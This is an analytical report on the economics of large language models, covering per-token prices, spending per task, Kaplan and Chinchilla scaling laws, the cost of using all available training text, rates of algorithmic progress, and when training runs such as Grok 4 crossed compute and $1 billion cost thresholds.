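A developer that finds a cheaper way to run its models can charge less or sell a larger model at the same price. Developers have mostly chosen to make their best models larger, and have cut prices on their lower-tier models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent and that of the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, but left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. Sol then cost 25 times as much as Luna, up from five times, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase for the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 5.

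Sevilla expected a compute shortage to have a similar effect, raising prices for the best models and pushing everyday users to smaller ones. Prices in late 2026 fit this prediction but don't confirm it, because the new top models are also much better and customers may be willing to pay more for them.

### Tokens and spending per task

Even at a constant price per token, the best models have become more expensive to use because they generate more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year. This range is rough because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

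Some of the progress on benchmarks came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

The best evidence on spending per user comes from OpenAI's researchers. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the dollar value of the AI its median researcher used each day. That value was close to zero in February 2026, about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it had reached $2,400 by November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

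At list prices, $2,400 would pay for about 570 agent-written reports like the $4.20 example in the previous section. Spending that much every day for 250 working days comes to $600,000, as much as a very high salary. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its real cost is lower.

Higher prices explain little of this growth. Spending rose 48-fold from April to November, while the output price of OpenAI's top model never rose by more than a factor of 1.7. The researchers mostly used more tokens. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

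These figures don't show how much of the increase comes from more tokens per task and how much from more tasks, but both seem to have grown. The share of people who gave OpenAI's coding agent at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of the year. Each week, over a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once.

Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenAI-sponsored agent program OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents that cost $1.3 million in a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is $13,000 per agent, compared with $3,000 in an optimised setup. The median OpenAI researcher uses about as much per day as five or six of Steinberger's agents did before optimisation.

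Most customers can't increase their token use this quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* gives a growth rate that, if it continued for a year, would multiply spending by about 4,000 and bring the median researcher to nearly $10 million a day. The chips to serve that growth don't exist. The world's capacity to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A small group can use 50 times as many tokens within months, but if everyone tried to, prices would rise or providers would have to ration access.

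### When the price falls and the bill rises

The effect of a price cut on a bill depends on how much usage grows:

growth of the bill = growth in tokens used ÷ fall in the price per token

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price falls tenfold and usage rises a hundredfold. Suppose a software company sends 1,000 bug reports a month to a model, which suggests a fix for each. A year later the same performance costs a tenth as much per token, and the company switches to an agent that reads the code, writes the fix and tests it.

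| | Suggested fixes | Agent, a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $40 | $4 | a tenth |
| Tokens per report | 2,000 | 200,000 | 100 times |
| Cost per report | $0.08 | $0.80 | 10 times |
| Monthly bill | $80 | $800 | 10 times |

If the company had kept asking only for suggestions, its bill would have dropped to $8. It pays more because it now buys something better. If the agent works well, the company may send it more reports and spend even more.

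A forecaster should choose the series that fits the question.

| Question | Series | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| When will something AI can already do become cheap enough for a given use? | Price of fixed performance | Falls 5x to 10x a year |
| What will a word from the best model cost? | Price of the top model | Down 2.5x since 2020, but up since 2024 |
| How much will customers spend, and how much compute will they need? | Spending per task, times the number of tasks | Up 3x to 18x a year per benchmark run with the best models |

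To estimate when AI will do a new kind of work for less than a person charges, a forecaster needs both the cost of the task when a model first manages it, which is often high, and the rate at which the cost of that fixed level of performance falls. If a model first solves a problem for $3,000 and a person charges $30, AI becomes cheaper after log(100) ÷ log(10) = 2 years if the cost falls 10x a year, or 2.9 years if it falls 5x.

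## Placing data, compute and cost on one scale

The compute needed to train on a given amount of text depends on the size of the model. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with 1 trillion. A price per word doesn't determine training compute either, because it corresponds to a number of parameters but not to an amount of training text. Only a budget converts directly to compute, through FLOP per dollar. To put all three on one axis, a forecaster needs a scaling law that gives the number of parameters and tokens for each amount of compute.

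*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots scores against loss. Finnveden chose loss over model size because OpenAI had trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones. Extending the trend in scores by model size would therefore have understated how well larger models could do with an amount of data suited to their size. Finnveden then used a scaling law to label each loss on the horizontal axis with the parameters, tokens and FLOP needed to reach it, so the lines for data and model size depend on that law.

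### The law behind the 2020 chart

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer improved, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = [(6.4 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ ÷ D]^0.103

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Many combinations of the two give the same loss. Finnveden picked the one with the lowest product 6 × N × D, which works out to

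D = 2.4 × 10¹³ × (N ÷ 6.4 × 10¹³)^0.74

A model ten times larger therefore gets 5.5 times as much text. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the formula gives about 310 billion tokens, almost exactly what OpenAI used.

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a law for the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can reach when text is unlimited. This law contradicts the limited-text formula at large scales, though it may seem better suited to a compute axis. Under the unlimited-text law, a developer with ten times as much compute trains a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text, but keeping overfitting under control at that size takes about 3.5 times as much text. The shortfall grows with scale until the unlimited-text law predicts a lower loss than such a small dataset allows.

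Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, and warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The three figures are not quite consistent, since training a model with 10¹² parameters on 10¹² tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7 × 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, which is seven times the compute they gave.

Finnveden's best explanation was that larger models learn more from each pass over a text, so they need fewer passes. Under the unlimited-text law, the number of passes keeps falling indefinitely, but a model needs at least one pass to learn from a text. Finnveden therefore used the limited-text formula for models above roughly a trillion parameters, assuming a single pass. The $1 billion line then corresponds to a model with 7.8 trillion parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the largest model used to fit the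 formula. Another set of constants from the same paper would have raised the compute estimates two- to fivefold, and Finnveden treated that as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute then depends on the square of either one:

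compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Differences in training explain much of the disagreement with the 2020 law. Kaplan and colleagues generally trained for a fixed 250,000 steps and lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) on the same schedule. DeepMind's researchers matched the schedule to the length of each run, and small models trained on more text then did much better than the older law implied.

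The next table gives the position of each line under both laws. The 2020 positions are recalculated from Kaplan and colleagues' constants.

| Line | Known amount | FLOP, 2020 law | FLOP, Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Common Crawl, as counted in 2020 | 1.4 × 10¹² tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| $1 billion at 2020 prices | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
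| One cent per word, 2020 | 3.1 × 10¹³ parameters | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Synapses in the brain | 2 × 10¹⁴ parameters | 6.8 × 10²⁸ | 4.8 × 10³⁰ |

The line for data moves left by a factor of 19, while the lines for model size move right by factors of 43 and 71. Both shifts happen because, when models need more text per parameter, developers use up a given amount of text with less compute and need more compute to train a model of a given size.

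Under the 2020 law, a developer could use 36 times GPT-3's compute before needing 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with less than twice GPT-3's compute under the Chinchilla law. By the Chinchilla law, GPT-3 was far too large for its training data, and the best choice with the same compute would have been about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

At $1 billion, the 2020 law gives 5.1 trillion tokens and the Chinchilla law gives 28 trillion. Newer counts of Common Crawl give 8.14 trillion tokens of cleaned English text in *Olmo 3*, which corresponds to 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and roughly 165 trillion tokens in the whole archive, counting one copy per address, which corresponds to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

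The ratio of 20 is itself approximate. DeepMind's researchers also fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

At the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP of the Common Crawl line, this formula gives the lowest loss at about 90 tokens per parameter. Using 90 instead of 20 would move a data line left by another factor of 4.5. The rest of this section uses the conventional 20.

### Whether money or text runs out first

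For a compute-optimal model, the cost of training on D tokens is

cost = 0.3 × D² ÷ FLOP per dollar

The table applies this to Villalobos and colleagues' median and 90 percent interval for the effective stock of text, and to the 400 trillion tokens they expect around 2028. It uses two rates, Finnveden's 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and the 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that a rented B200 provided in late 2026.

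| Usable text (trillion tokens) | Training FLOP | Cost at 2020 rate | Cost at late-2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | $13 billion | $7 billion |
| 300 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | $113 billion | $60 billion |
| 400 | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | $200 billion | $107 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁹ | $1.3 trillion | $670 billion |

On these figures, cost limits training long before the supply of text does. A $1 billion run in late 2026 would use 39 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the 400 trillion. In 2020, using all 400 trillion tokens would have cost more than Google's cash holdings, which Finnveden put at about $130 billion.

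The late-2026 price of $107 billion is based on hourly rental rates, which nobody would pay for a job that would keep 1.7 million B200s busy for a year. At the five-year contract rates of 0.8 to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the same run would cost $30 billion to $60 billion. The run would use about a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, the largest known run.

The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the stock. Cost rises with the square of the data, so a tenfold range in the amount of text becomes a hundredfold range in cost. If the true stock is 100 trillion tokens, a developer with $7 billion could use all of it.

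### A model that doesn't fit the axis

A model with few active parameters can train on much more text than a compute-optimal model with the same compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That much compute costs about $22 million at the late-2026 rate. A compute-optimal model would use it to train on only 5.7 trillion tokens.

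On the Chinchilla axis, this model could be in any of four places:

- at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by its compute;
- at 3.3 × 10²⁶, by its training text;
- at 2.9 × 10²³, by its active parameters;
- at 3.1 × 10²⁶, by the 1.6 trillion total parameters that *DeepSeek-V4* gives.

The highest position is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Two of them are nearly the same because DeepSeek used about 21 tokens per total parameter, though that may be chance. A chart that includes models like DeepSeek's should place them by compute and label each with its number of tokens.

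DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 670 tokens per active parameter, 34 times the Chinchilla ratio. If a developer kept that ratio and scaled up to 400 trillion tokens, the model would have about 590 billion active parameters, and training it would take

6 × 5.9 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That costs $3.2 billion at the late-2026 rate, compared with $107 billion for the compute-optimal model. Keeping the model at 49 billion active parameters would lower the cost to about $260 million. The model would then train on about 8,200 tokens per active parameter, only slightly more than JD.com used for JoyAI-LLM Flash.

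Whether a developer runs out of money or text first depends on how many active parameters the model has. At the late-2026 rate, $1 billion could train a model with up to 190 billion active parameters on all 400 trillion tokens. With a smaller model, the developer would run out of text before spending the full $1 billion.

### How later models compared with the chart

Finnveden checked the chart twice as new models appeared. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had fitted S-shaped curves to the GPT-3 models' scores, rescaled so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was Finnveden's guess at the best possible score. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (Finnveden, 2022) kept those curves unchanged and added crosses for PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens but hadn't reported a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the model's size and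 data using the 2020 law. That law recommends about 720 billion tokens for a model of that size, close to the number Google used.

PaLM's average score was right on the trend, but the categories differed:

- above the trend: SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests;
- on the trend: common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension;
- below the trend: filling in missing words, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering factual questions.

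PaLM also made large gains on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. Finnveden put little weight on the average, because counting every category equally was arbitrary. PaLM was two years newer than GPT-3, and Google reported several improvements in method. Those improvements should have put PaLM above a trend based on size and data alone, so Finnveden suspected that it was really somewhat below the trend.

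When readers of the 2022 update asked how the Chinchilla law would change the forecast, one of them extended the curves in DeepMind's paper by eye and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP could now achieve what would have taken 10²⁷ under the 2020 law. Finnveden replied that this ignored the contradiction between Kaplan and colleagues' laws, which had already forced the chart to use more data at large scales. With Finnveden's version of the 2020 law, DeepMind's loss formula gives a compute saving of about 7 times at 10²⁷ FLOP and about 3 times for PaLM. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a saving of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of the day.

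The same discussion covered how the Chinchilla law affects forecasts based on the brain. The law brings the target closer if the target is good scores at a certain loss, but moves it further away if the target is a model with as many parameters as Cotra's forecast calls for, because a model that size needs more text. When Finnveden put the new ratio into a copy of Cotra's model, the median compute requirement rose by a factor of about 300.

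In 2023 Finnveden redrew the chart with PaLM-2 and GPT-4 added and a Chinchilla axis showing reducible loss, the part above 1.69 in DeepMind's formula. PaLM's parameter and token counts go straight into the formula. For the GPT-3 models, Finnveden took the loss that Brown and colleagues reported, used a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues to work out the smallest model and dataset that would reach it, and put those numbers into the formula. Using the actual 300 billion tokens would have counted text that the small models probably hadn't made good use of. The choice changes the estimated compute by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself.

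The inputs for the new models were less certain. According to a press leak, PaLM-2 had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens, which implies 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finnveden considered 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP plausible, and PaLM-2's average score was consistent with that range. For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed compute-optimal training. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the trend on grade-school science, matched it on everyday events, and fell short on pronoun resolution and on reading questions that require arithmetic. Its average score was again on trend.

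This is a good record for curves fitted to one family of models. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports a more systematic test, in which similar curves predicted average scores across a tenfold increase in compute with a mean error of 6 percentage points. PaLM used 8 times GPT-3's compute and GPT-4 used about 64 times, so GPT-4 was the harder test. But GPT-4's scores on all four of its benchmarks were close to the maximum, where even a much better model can't score far above the curve.

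### Better algorithms

Finnveden warned in 2020 that new architectures or training methods could make models 10 to 100 times as compute-efficient within five years. Such improvements lower the loss reached with a given amount of compute, so a line at 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to higher and higher scores over time. They don't affect how much text Common Crawl holds or how many operations $1 billion buys.

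Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this happens from the losses of 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard text datasets. They started from the Chinchilla loss formula and let each parameter and each token become more effective every year. In their fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They also found that more compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

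If that rate had continued, six years of progress would have made compute 2⁹ = 512 times as effective. The 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that $1 billion rented in late 2026 would then do the work of

4.5 × 10²⁶ × 512 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods

which would have cost almost $1 trillion at 2020 prices. That is at the top of the range that Finnveden thought would probably bring near-perfect scores. By comparison, cheaper hardware moved the line by a factor of only 1.9.

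A more direct experiment gives a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one dataset isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different ones. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 44, or by half every 13 months, which is near the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval. At that rate, $1 billion in late 2026 would be worth about $83 billion on the 2020 chart.

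Patel and Han's largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and some improvements help more at larger scales, including the Chinchilla ratio, judging by the savings calculated above. Ho and colleagues' data stop in 2023, so applying their rate to 2026 is an extrapolation. The true figure could be well outside the range of 44 to 512, but even 44 is large enough to make a compute line from 2020 nearly useless for predicting scores in 2026. These gains already include the Chinchilla saving, so a forecaster who shifts the axis for both would count it twice.

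Patel and Han's result also affects the data lines. If most of the progress came from selecting and cleaning text better, a model learns more from a token in a 2025 dataset than from one in a 2019 dataset. Token counts then understate how much the data has improved, just as FLOP counts understate progress in training.

The two updates are weak evidence against very fast algorithmic progress, since they rely on only four nearly solved benchmarks and an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months, GPT-4's compute should have been as effective as almost 20 times as much compute in 2020. The Chinchilla axis already allows for part of that gain, but Finnveden still expected GPT-4 to beat its estimated position, and it didn't.

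### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders had no series of losses for the leading closed models until late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress and base safety standards partly on it.

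METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A steady increase in compute can't explain the break. Under a formula like DeepMind's, multiplying compute by the same factor every year lowers the loss by a little less each time. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the yearly factor must be raised to at least the power of 7.1. If OpenAI's effective compute (the actual compute times the gains from better methods) had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow more than 130-fold a year, or about 40-fold over the nine months from February to November.

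A sudden 40-fold gain is less surprising if OpenAI was catching up. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Two years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate is a factor of 8, so a fivefold increase in actual compute would be enough to explain the rest. The loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the whole period since late 2022, roughly twice the early rate and a third of the recent one.

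The early part of the series fits this explanation. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. The slow decline that METR uses as its baseline may therefore reflect how little OpenAI was scaling up more than what was possible. This doesn't rule out a real acceleration in research. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, catching up will no longer be enough to explain it.

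The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small, and it isn't clear whether the figures account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. Finnveden ran into a similar problem in 2022. DeepMind's formula has a floor of 1.69, and Kaplan and colleagues had guessed about 1.7, but the two groups used different datasets and tokenizers, so the agreement means little. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens would remove most of the tokenizer effect.

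Even a perfect measure of pretraining loss would miss much of what makes recent models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

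Finnveden's method assumed that loss was a good proxy for benchmark scores. That was reasonable for GPT-3, whose scores came directly from pretraining, but it fails when comparing models like GPT-4o and o3. A compute line can still show what a training run costs and, if the number of tokens per parameter is stated, how much text it uses. Forecasting a score from the same line also requires knowing when the developer trained the model and how much reinforcement learning followed. For a model trained in late 2026, the score on a 2020 curve is closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

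## When training runs reach a compute or spending threshold

A developer can afford a training run once its budget buys enough compute. Cotra's 2020 report used this rule to forecast when someone could train an AI that would transform society:

budget for the largest run × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP required

All three terms change over time. According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that after 2025 the budget would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. Using 2.5 years for algorithms, the gap between the two sides shrinks each year by a factor of

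2^(1 ÷ 2) × 2^(1 ÷ 2.5) × 2^(1 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 2.5

Cotra started from a $1 billion training run in 2025, which at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lowest of Cotra's brain-based estimates, which starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32, has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 25 times as much. If the compute a developer can afford grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a developer could afford this run after log(25) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 3.5 years, in 2028. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 5 percent, and the median date across all the estimates was around 2050.

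We can now compare the starting values with the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4. The table also includes superforecasters' median answers from 2022. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

| | Budget for largest run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Superforecasters, for 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
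| Grok 4, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimates) | $490 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Cotra's compute figure was very close, but only because two errors cancelled out. Cotra's forecast budget was twice what xAI seems to have spent, and each dollar bought 2.5 times as much compute as Cotra expected. The superforecasters predicted the price of compute more accurately but underestimated the budget by a factor of 14. Company spending seems to be the hardest part of the rule to forecast.

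### What makes training compute grow

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5x a year. It also reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2x a year, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

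Some of that money paid for longer runs. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 leading models and found that training time had grown 1.4x a year (90 percent interval of 1.3x to 1.5x). Dividing the 5x by 1.4 and by 1.49 leaves 2.4x growth in spending on the cluster, the linked chips used for training.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More money spent on the cluster | 2.4 | 54% |
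| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |

The 2.4 is only a remainder, but a direct estimate is almost the same. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of buying the hardware used to train the largest models rose 2.5x a year from 2016 to 2023.

An older Epoch AI analysis counts chips instead of dollars. From 2018 on, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x, and training time 1.53x. Better utilisation may have added another 1.1x, but only 22 models had usable figures.

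Training time can't keep growing at this pace. If a run has to finish by a certain date, starting earlier gives it more time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous yearly rate g, a run of L years achieves an amount of work proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1 ÷ g. With Epoch AI's medians of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware, the best length is

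1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

On the current trend, leading runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5x to about 3.6x a year, unless developers expanded their clusters faster. The limit is approximate. If algorithms improve only as fast as Patel and Han measured, doubling in efficiency every 13 months, the best length is about 13 months.

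Even when the overall trend is steady, compute can also differ greatly between models. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Extending the trend from GPT-4.5 would have overestimated GPT-5's compute.

### Whether anyone has crossed the $1 billion line

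Grok 4 passed Finnveden's $1 billion threshold of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. Epoch got the same cost from two methods. The first multiplies the hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. The second adds the value the chips lost during the run to the $25 million to $62 million cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

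These estimates rely on vague public statements by xAI, and they imply unusually high utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 57 percent utilisation. Either xAI used 8-bit numbers for part of the training or one of the estimates is wrong. At 40 percent utilisation, the same hours would yield 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

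GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, may have reached the threshold before Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale give 185 million H100-hours and a cost of about $390 million. At 40 percent utilisation, that is 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just past the threshold. The ends of the ranges give 1.2 and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 could also have fallen well short.

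Whether Grok 4 was a $1 billion run depends on the prices.

| Method of pricing Grok 4 | Cost |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Finnveden's 2020 rate | $2.1 billion |
| 246 million H100-hours at 2025 rents | $490 million |
| 246 million H100-hours at $3.08, the late-2026 rent | $760 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the late-2026 B200 rate | $1.1 billion |

The last two rows use prices from the same time. They differ because the B200 rate assumes 40 percent utilisation, while the H100-hours imply 57 percent. Only the second row estimates what xAI paid.

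Passing the compute line and spending $1 billion are therefore separate events. A developer had passed the compute line by July 2025. There is no public record of a final training run that cost $1 billion, although several forecasts predicted one by now. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. On Epoch AI's figures, the cost of GPT-4.5 reaches $1 billion only if the cluster size, the length of the run and the price are all near the top of their ranges.

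Cottier and colleagues expected the first $1 billion run by the start of 2027. They extended the cost of GPT-4, which they put at $40 million in March 2023, by 2.4x a year:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The same trend gives only about $300 million for July 2025, less than Grok 4's $490 million. Starting from $490 million, costs would reach $1 billion in spring 2026 if they grew 2.4x a year, or in early 2026 at Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5x.

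The leading companies could certainly pay for such a run. Anthropic's bill for computing and data centres came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a $1 billion run would have taken about a tenth of one quarter's spending. The chips exist too. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in

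2.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 400,000 seconds, or less than five days

Even a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would take only about twenty days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a run of this size needs at least 200,000 GPUs, less than a seventh of Colossus 2's capacity. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a forecasting question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

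If training compute had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025 and about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. But Grok 4 was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026. Given the closed labs' spending, it is much more likely that they have trained larger models without disclosing the compute than that growth has slowed sharply.

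### What a training cost includes

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost about $5.6 million to train, based on 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. This covers only the final run and, as DeepSeek's report states, excludes earlier research and experiments. It is also a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to pay. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and the same number of H100s would cost about $100 million at late-2026 server prices plus 25% for networking.

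The gap was similar for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million they give for the final run. They charge a run only for the value its chips lose while it lasts:

cost of run = value of chips at the start × 0.32 × length of run in years

The 0.32 comes from the pace at which newer chips make old ones less valuable, which takes away about 28 percent of a chip's value in a year. Suppose that OpenAI's chips had been on the market for two years and that the run took 100 days. The chips would have started with 52 percent of their original value, so the run would have cost

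$800 million × 0.52 × 0.32 × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ $37 million

Electricity accounts for most of the small difference. The purchase price is a better guide to who can afford to enter the business than the cost of the run, which is more useful for estimating the revenue needed to recover the spending on a model.

Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates, which gave costs about twice as high on average but nearly the same growth, 2.5x a year. They prefer the other method for leading models because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals.

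For a few models, Cottier and colleagues also included the cost of experiments and staff. The chips used over the whole development of GPT-4 cost about $90 million, more than twice as much as those in the final run. Across GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, hardware was 47 to 64 percent of the full cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. For GPT-4, the hardware share implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million. The staff estimates are rough because they depend on guesses about how much time each person listed on a paper spent on the model and what stock in a young company was worth.

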